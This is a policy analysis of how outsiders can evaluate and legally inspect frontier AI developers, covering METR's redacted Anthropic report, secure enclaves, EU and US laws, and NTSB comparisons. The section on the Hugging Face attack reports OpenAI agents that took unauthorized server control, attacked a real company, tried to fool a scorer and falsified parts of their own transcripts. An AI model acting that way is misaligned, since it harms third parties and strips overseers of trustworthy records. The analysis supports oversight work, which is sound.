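Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because anyone worried that AI development is moving too fast has a reason not to publish instructions for accelerating it. But it also makes the case for withholding evidence stronger when the evidence is more alarming. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

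The value of that judgement depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine them. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous. If METR had instead seen a single decisive number, its word would have been nearly as good as the number. Here, though, Cotra's objection is strong, because readers mainly lack the chance to interpret the evidence for themselves.

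The access still produced a finding that no one could have made without it. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and Anthropic let it publish all of this.

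An evaluator who expects heavy redaction can negotiate some protections in advance. The agreement could let the evaluator state whether public evidence alone supports each major conclusion. It could set a date on which redactions expire, since details of this year's training methods will be worth much less to a rival in two years. It could also let a second evaluator read the complete version and say publicly whether it agrees. Of the three, a second evaluator would probably have been most useful in November, because so much depended on one team's interpretation.

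### The negotiations over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) describes how companies bargain over these terms. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

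The two people said both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while they became familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve entire reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts.

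The sources were anonymous, but METR's publications allow a partial check on Anthropic's reply. A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although METR had worked with the company for more than a year. In November, METR decided its own methods and findings, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. So the reply is fairly accurate about who controlled the conclusions under the newer terms, but not about who controlled the evidence.

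The proposed restrictions on staff would have drawbacks of their own. An employee who watches the evaluators may prevent a leak, but will also learn which questions worry them and may make colleagues less candid. The ban on working at two companies would weaken Apollo's case for outside specialists, which depends on using the same expertise at several developers. It would also require more people. If each of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* needed as much staff time as the study at Anthropic, METR would need ten people who could not replace one another. A waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival as an employee would address much of the same fear with fewer drawbacks.

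Another person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. METR's study is an extreme case, because the speed of Anthropic's progress and the reasons for it would interest a regulator about as much as a competitor. The overlap would be much smaller in a study of whether a model deletes databases without permission, and it would be harder to defend a company that redacted most of the evidence.

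### Objections to embedded evaluators

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target because one break-in might yield secrets from all of them.

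Embedding reduces this risk if the evaluators leave the data on the company's machines. But it increases another, because people who spend eleven weeks inside a company learn how it trains its models and keep that knowledge when they leave. The company takes the same risk with every employee who resigns, and a large developer has many more former employees than evaluators. This suggests that contracts like those employees sign could manage the risk, though it doesn't make the risk acceptable.

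The more serious objection is that access depends on the companies' goodwill. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety group, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that the companies' efforts were good but rested only on their goodwill, which he thought insufficient. A company that dislikes a report can decline the next one or choose a more agreeable evaluator, which is why experts told Reuters that independence is a concern while Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. METR's admissions about the *Frontier Risk Report* show that this dependence affects even an organisation that takes no money from these companies, and the effect would presumably be stronger on one that relies on their fees.

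The agreement can reduce this dependence. A term of two or three years gives anger over any one report time to fade before renewal. A duty to announce when each project starts, and why if it ends early, would prevent projects from being ended quietly. If each company had several evaluators, as the Forum's letter proposed, losing one would do less damage. But without a law, a company can refuse all of these terms.

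Critics also object to who the evaluators are. Curi reports that some people at METR have drawn attention for their ties to the companies they would be policing and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR.

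These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions, because people who fear AI might exaggerate its dangers and people with friends at a company might play them down. The two biases wouldn't neatly cancel out. METR's findings at Anthropic offer some reassurance about exaggeration, because according to Mowshowitz the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Publishing the evidence would address both concerns better, because people without such ties could check the reasoning. When a company redacts most of the evidence, readers must rely more on the evaluators' word and so have more reason to ask who the evaluators are.

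It is hard to find evaluators with no connections to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the field of outside assessment relatively new and says such assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to the work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong but hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. Most people with that understanding have probably worked for or with a developer.

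Consultancies and defence contractors can supply staff from outside this circle. Booz Allen, a large contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI criticised many existing evaluations for looking only at performance. But a firm that is new to frontier models will depend on the developer to explain them, which is the reason Anthropic gives for approving new firms' reports. A mixed team would cover more of the gaps, because specialists know where to look and people from other fields have less to lose by offending an AI company.

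### Inspecting without copying

Some of the fear of leaks is about files being copied, and technology can help prevent that. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine threats to remote evaluations and safeguards that could protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. The simplest safeguard is a secure room. The developer puts the material on a computer with no outside connection, evaluators leave their phones at the door, and someone checks their notes on the way out. This works for reading transcripts or documents, but whoever checks the notes learns what the evaluators found interesting.

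A secure enclave offers stronger protection for both sides. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine should not be able to read. An evaluation could run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the tests, and both inspect it.
2. The processor loads the program, computes its checksum and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Both sides can then confirm that the agreed program is running.
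3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the scores.

The arrangement keeps the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. This protection depends on the chip, and researchers have broken the security of such chips before. The arrangement also suits a fixed test much better than an investigation. Someone trying to find out why an agent deleted a database must see one result before deciding what to try next, and the developer must consent to each new program.

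Enclaves could also make redacted evidence somewhat easier to trust. Suppose Anthropic put its secret benchmark scores into an enclave and METR's program calculated the growth rate from them. Anyone could then confirm that the published 1.9 came from that program and those data. Other researchers could submit programs with different assumptions. But too many results would reveal the secret scores. For example, anyone who knew the average score of ten models and the average of nine of them could calculate the tenth model's score. The enclave also wouldn't detect false scores.

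Auditors also need proof of which model produced a response. Without it, an auditor who tests a model through an interface has to trust that the developer has not substituted a safer one. The developer can first publish a checksum of the weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. A hardware enclave can then sign each response together with the checksum of the model that produced it. A mathematical proof can establish the same thing without special hardware, but for a large model it takes far more computing power than generating the response.

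Spot checks take less computation. An inspector on the developer's premises picks responses at random and reruns them on the committed weights. If the developer had used another model for 1% of responses, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution. If it had done so for 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%. Even when the developer has used the committed weights, a rerun can differ from the original response because of rounding and the random choice of words. The developer therefore has to save the settings that determine the random choices, and the inspector has to decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate.

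The proof would reveal, for example, if a filter had passed an auditor's question to an older model. It would not show whether the model was safe, and it would show which instructions or filters surrounded the model only if the developer had committed to those as well.

None of these methods would have made much difference to the redactions in November. An enclave can hide weights and scores from an evaluator, but METR's work required people to read confidential material, question staff and form a view, and Anthropic objected to letting them describe that material. A proof about one model also cannot reveal that another exists. To look for undeclared models, an inspector needs records of what the company's computers were doing, and staff who can explain those records without a minder in the room.

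## Using the law to compel inspection

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Laws on frontier AI can take that choice away from a company, either by requiring it to tell officials when something has gone wrong or by giving someone else the power to inspect and find out what it was. Legislators have mostly imposed duties to report, which are inexpensive but work only if the developer notices the event, recognises that the law covers it and describes it honestly.

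The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. Similar state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill, is pending in Congress. Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | What the developer must hand over | May an official examine the model? | Highest ordinary penalty |
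|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, or a request from the European Commission | Information about the incident; on request, documents and access to the model | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | A short report within 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same kind of incident; in Illinois, also a yearly audit from 2028 | A short report, within 72 hours in New York; in Illinois, also evidence for the auditor | No | $1 million for a first violation in New York |
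| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A more broadly defined incident, plus regular audits | A report within 72 hours; for auditors, records, staff and systems | Not directly, but officials can order a new assessment and read it unredacted | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Dates the companies agreed to | Whatever they agree to show the auditors they hire | No | None |

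### What the European Union can demand

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

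The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

Signatories also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before its release, unless they cannot find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one. After release, they are to give some evaluators, whom they choose themselves, free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access roughly matches the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three Access Levels.

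Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its own powers, which go much further and don't require an incident. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets it request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. If that is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

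Article 92 mentions only access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, clarifies that the Commission can demand the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors did, so that the company doesn't learn their tests.

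On paper, this is the strongest inspection power in the table, but it has gaps. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, so a company can dispute whether inspectors need the weights. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions interviews with staff. The Commission can send a company written questions, but Anthropic learned from people rather than from files that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about its training environments.

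If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for it. Only the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, and it too depends on voluntary cooperation. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model for testing in Britain.

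The Commission could now enforce a request with a fine, but a model like Mythos Preview would still be a hard case. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, and a company that doesn't offer a model to anyone in the EU can argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The Commission's power may therefore be most open to challenge for the models that outsiders know least about.

### State laws that ask for a report

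*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three state laws define a critical safety incident in identical terms. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt.

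A report needs to contain little more than the date and a brief summary. These laws give officials no special power to obtain more information, and Arnold and Llerena want legislators to add one. They also criticise rules that stop some states from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. An Illinois agency could receive a warning that matters to national security and be unable to pass it to anyone equipped to respond.

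Illinois will go further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to do so. The audits start in 2028, so an investigator can't use them for anything that happens in 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill has sponsors from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor, Erin Houchin, as calling the escape of OpenAI's agents that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control, so three of its four triggers require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe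 that an incident has occurred.

The bill's inspection powers depend on a company's size. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its remit would cover models the company uses only internally.

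Several clauses would settle matters that METR had to negotiate:

- The verifier gets timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must disclose any material limit on what it could see.
- It sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot block it or soften it first.
- The company may redact the public version only as far as reasonably necessary, and must describe and justify each cut.
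- Officials can read the full report and the evidence behind it, and can have a disputed redaction reviewed within 30 days.
- After an incident, the government can order an extra assessment at any time.

Officials would still learn about the model mainly from the verifier, because the bill gives them no right to query it or examine its weights themselves. Their strongest power is an emergency order to stop a model's development or use, with fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. But they could issue the order only when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

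The fines differ more than they appear to in the table. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's cap is $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's fine for one continuing violation would reach that amount after 600 days. California's maximum for a single violation equals about 26 minutes of the company's revenue.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same areas. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of that clause. Investigators would gain more than they lost if the bill passed as written, because the state laws provide for so little inspection, but not if Congress kept the clause and weakened the rest of the bill.

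The bill had not become law by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted in August to add language on containing AI systems. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

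### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. So when the companies choose their auditors, some of the standards those auditors would presumably apply will not be settled.

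The deadlines implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. A company that misses one breaks a public promise to the president, which may harm the company, but no law provides for a fine. The accord could still matter if it gets auditors into companies that have never had any. Their reports will be more useful if the contracts include terms like those in the FRONTIER Act, especially one requiring auditors to send their reports to the government and the company at the same time.

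### The Hugging Face attack under each set of rules

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. The attack injured nobody and caused damage far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for deception soon after OpenAI's disclosure and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell. METR's August report makes this condition look much easier to meet, because agents had tried to fool the scorer and had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

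2. *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.* This is arguably true. ExploitGym tested whether agents could hack a given target, and OpenAI had not planned for them to attack a real company.

3. *The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Someone could answer that hundreds of agents cooperating in a real attack point in that direction. A company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

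All the conditions must hold at once, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether deception took place. In this case, the best evidence of deception emerged only after three visits by outside investigators. A report would also have added little, since OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than the law requires.

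Whether EU law applies is doubtful for other reasons. The attackers took credentials and private code, and it is unclear whether that counts as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection rights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model. The exemption is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. If the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, it would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement.

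The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 whether or not the attack was reportable, and it has already sent OpenAI questions about security and monitoring. It could ask for training records that were outside METR's scope. But the exemption for models in development might obstruct a demand for the internal model itself, which OpenAI has encrypted.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have applied, perhaps even before the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a company server. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if this counted as one, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A prompt report might not have stopped them, but it would have given an official a reason to ask why OpenAI was restarting the tests.

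### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Officials without a suitable AI law can use powers that apply to any company. State attorneys general can usually demand documents and sworn answers when they suspect a breach of consumer protection law, even before they sue. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that after the attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation. The preservation demands may prove more valuable than the investigation, because a subpoena can't recover transcripts that have already been deleted.

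Members of Congress have mostly sent letters. In one published by the Office of Representative Casar, House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. After the August reports, the same office objected in a follow-up letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publication. The Democrats were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena themselves. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, is better placed to press for answers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details".

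In a letter citing The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the outside audit and allowing data on only a single week. METR's agreed period was longer, though the fullest set of transcripts covered only the week of the attack. The office also cited researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If so, the audit missed part of the operation because its scope was too narrow, and outsiders found some of that part without any legal power.

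In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through discovery. The American federal rules allow a party to inspect, test and sample electronic material as well as read it, so a judge could order a developer to let the plaintiff's expert run tests on a model, perhaps in a locked room on the developer's premises. A court can overrule a company that wants to keep records sealed, as the December order to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations shows.

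Discovery happens only if someone sues, however, and Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to. A case can take years, and the judge may limit discovery to what is proportionate to the dispute. A settlement ends the search for evidence, and a protective order can stop the plaintiff from sharing what it found. Lawsuits are better for deciding what a company owes one victim than for finding out whether its other models have the same fault.

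### The UK committee and METR's report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November report on the company's rate of progress, including the evidence Anthropic had redacted. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, repeated the company's earlier argument that the redacted material could speed up other developers. The redactions make METR's work harder to check, which she called "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

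In a reply that day with the same title, Byrne (2026) argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's letter does not address that point. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it evidently thinks some outsiders can keep it confidential. It might reply that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak than a specialist group with codenames for its models, but it would need to support that claim.

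The committee can do little if Anthropic refuses again. It can "send for persons, papers and records", but Hannah White's *In contempt?* explains that only witnesses within the UK have to obey. Anthropic has a British office, but the documents are probably in California. If someone defies a committee's order, the whole House can order them to comply and then find them in contempt, which in practice means a formal reprimand, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*.

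The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* describes how Dominic Cummings, a former campaign director, ignored such orders in 2018. The House reprimanded him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. A company that sells to British customers and works with the government may care more about its reputation than Cummings did.

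Other British politicians are still asking which duties exist. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The business committee planned to ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting, according to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

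### What air-accident investigators can do

Critics of the METR investigation wanted something closer to an air-crash inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which conducts these inquiries in the United States, has powers that AI investigators lack.

| Matter | NTSB | AI investigators in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Operators must immediately report certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt | State laws mostly wait for harm |
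| Recording | Airliners must carry flight recorders | No comparable rule covers agents in a company's internal tests |
| Preserving evidence | The operator must keep the wreckage and recordings until the Board takes custody or releases them | Somebody usually has to demand it |
| Examination | Investigators can enter the site, inspect records and test parts | The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market; American investigators need consent or a court |
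| Witnesses | The Board can compel testimony | Contracted evaluators interview whomever the company makes available |
| Publication | The Board writes and publishes its own report | The company can often redact the text |

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones. American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that companies take less legal risk by taking part in an investigation. The European Commission can fine a company using information the company gave it. That gives companies a reason to cooperate only as far as they must, which is an argument for having a separate body investigate causes.

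Engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer usually help with air investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the Board controls the inquiry and writes the conclusions. The same arrangement would have let OpenAI's researchers explain the transcripts to METR without giving the company a say over scope or quotations.

Cockpit recordings, like a model's raw reasoning, are revealing and easy to misuse. The Board is not allowed to release the audio, but it decides for itself which parts are relevant and publishes a transcript of them. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 excerpts of reasoning. An independent board might have published no more, but readers would have known that the company had not chosen the limit.

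The comparison with the NTSB has limits. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. It can also examine a broken engine without giving anyone the means to build one, whereas a model's weights are the whole product, and an investigator's copy could be leaked or stolen. An AI board would therefore do most of its work on the developer's premises.

### Objections to compulsory inspection

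Companies' main objection is that inspection exposes trade secrets, and the EU's procedure partly answers it. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and describe each redaction, and can treat the material as not confidential if the company fails. It can also disclose a genuine secret if the public interest is strong enough, after giving the company a chance to object. These rules limit exaggerated claims of secrecy, but they do not prevent theft. When a reporter asked how the Commission would protect a model it had access to, its spokesman offered no specifics, according to The Decoder.

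The Commission's power to switch off a developer's logging adds to the risk of leaks. Switching it off stops the company from learning the inspectors' questions, but it also removes a record that could show who leaked something. The two sides could instead have a third party keep the log and open it only if they suspected a leak.

It is also doubtful that officials would understand what they found. Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the expertise and will need to hire staff and rely partly on outside auditors. The EU can appoint independent experts, but when judging their independence it must consider any contract they had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against METR, Apollo Research and most others who have done this work. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a government can build expertise, though the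 institute has no legal right to the models it tests.

Mandatory reporting can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it can reduce its duties by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting a minimum standard for the assessments and letting companies report some findings anonymously and in aggregate. They would also accept a brief notice first and a full account after the company has dealt with the emergency.

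The objection that has grown most in recent months is political. An administration that controls the inspectors could be lenient with companies it likes or use inspections to punish companies it dislikes. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's testing centre, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

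The FRONTIER Act would not remove this danger. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, and could issue an emergency order even if that official disagreed. A company could get a hearing within 30 days of asking, but until a final order replaced the provisional one, it could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, a long time to keep a leading model off the market for a bad reason.

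The bill would make political favouritism harder to hide. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the verifiers' reports and could sue a developer themselves, although a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, even if the administration disliked the findings. Congress would get a copy of every emergency order within three days. These safeguards would make it harder for an official to bury a damaging report. They would do less to stop an official from making sure that the verifier never writes one, so their value would depend heavily on who gets a licence.
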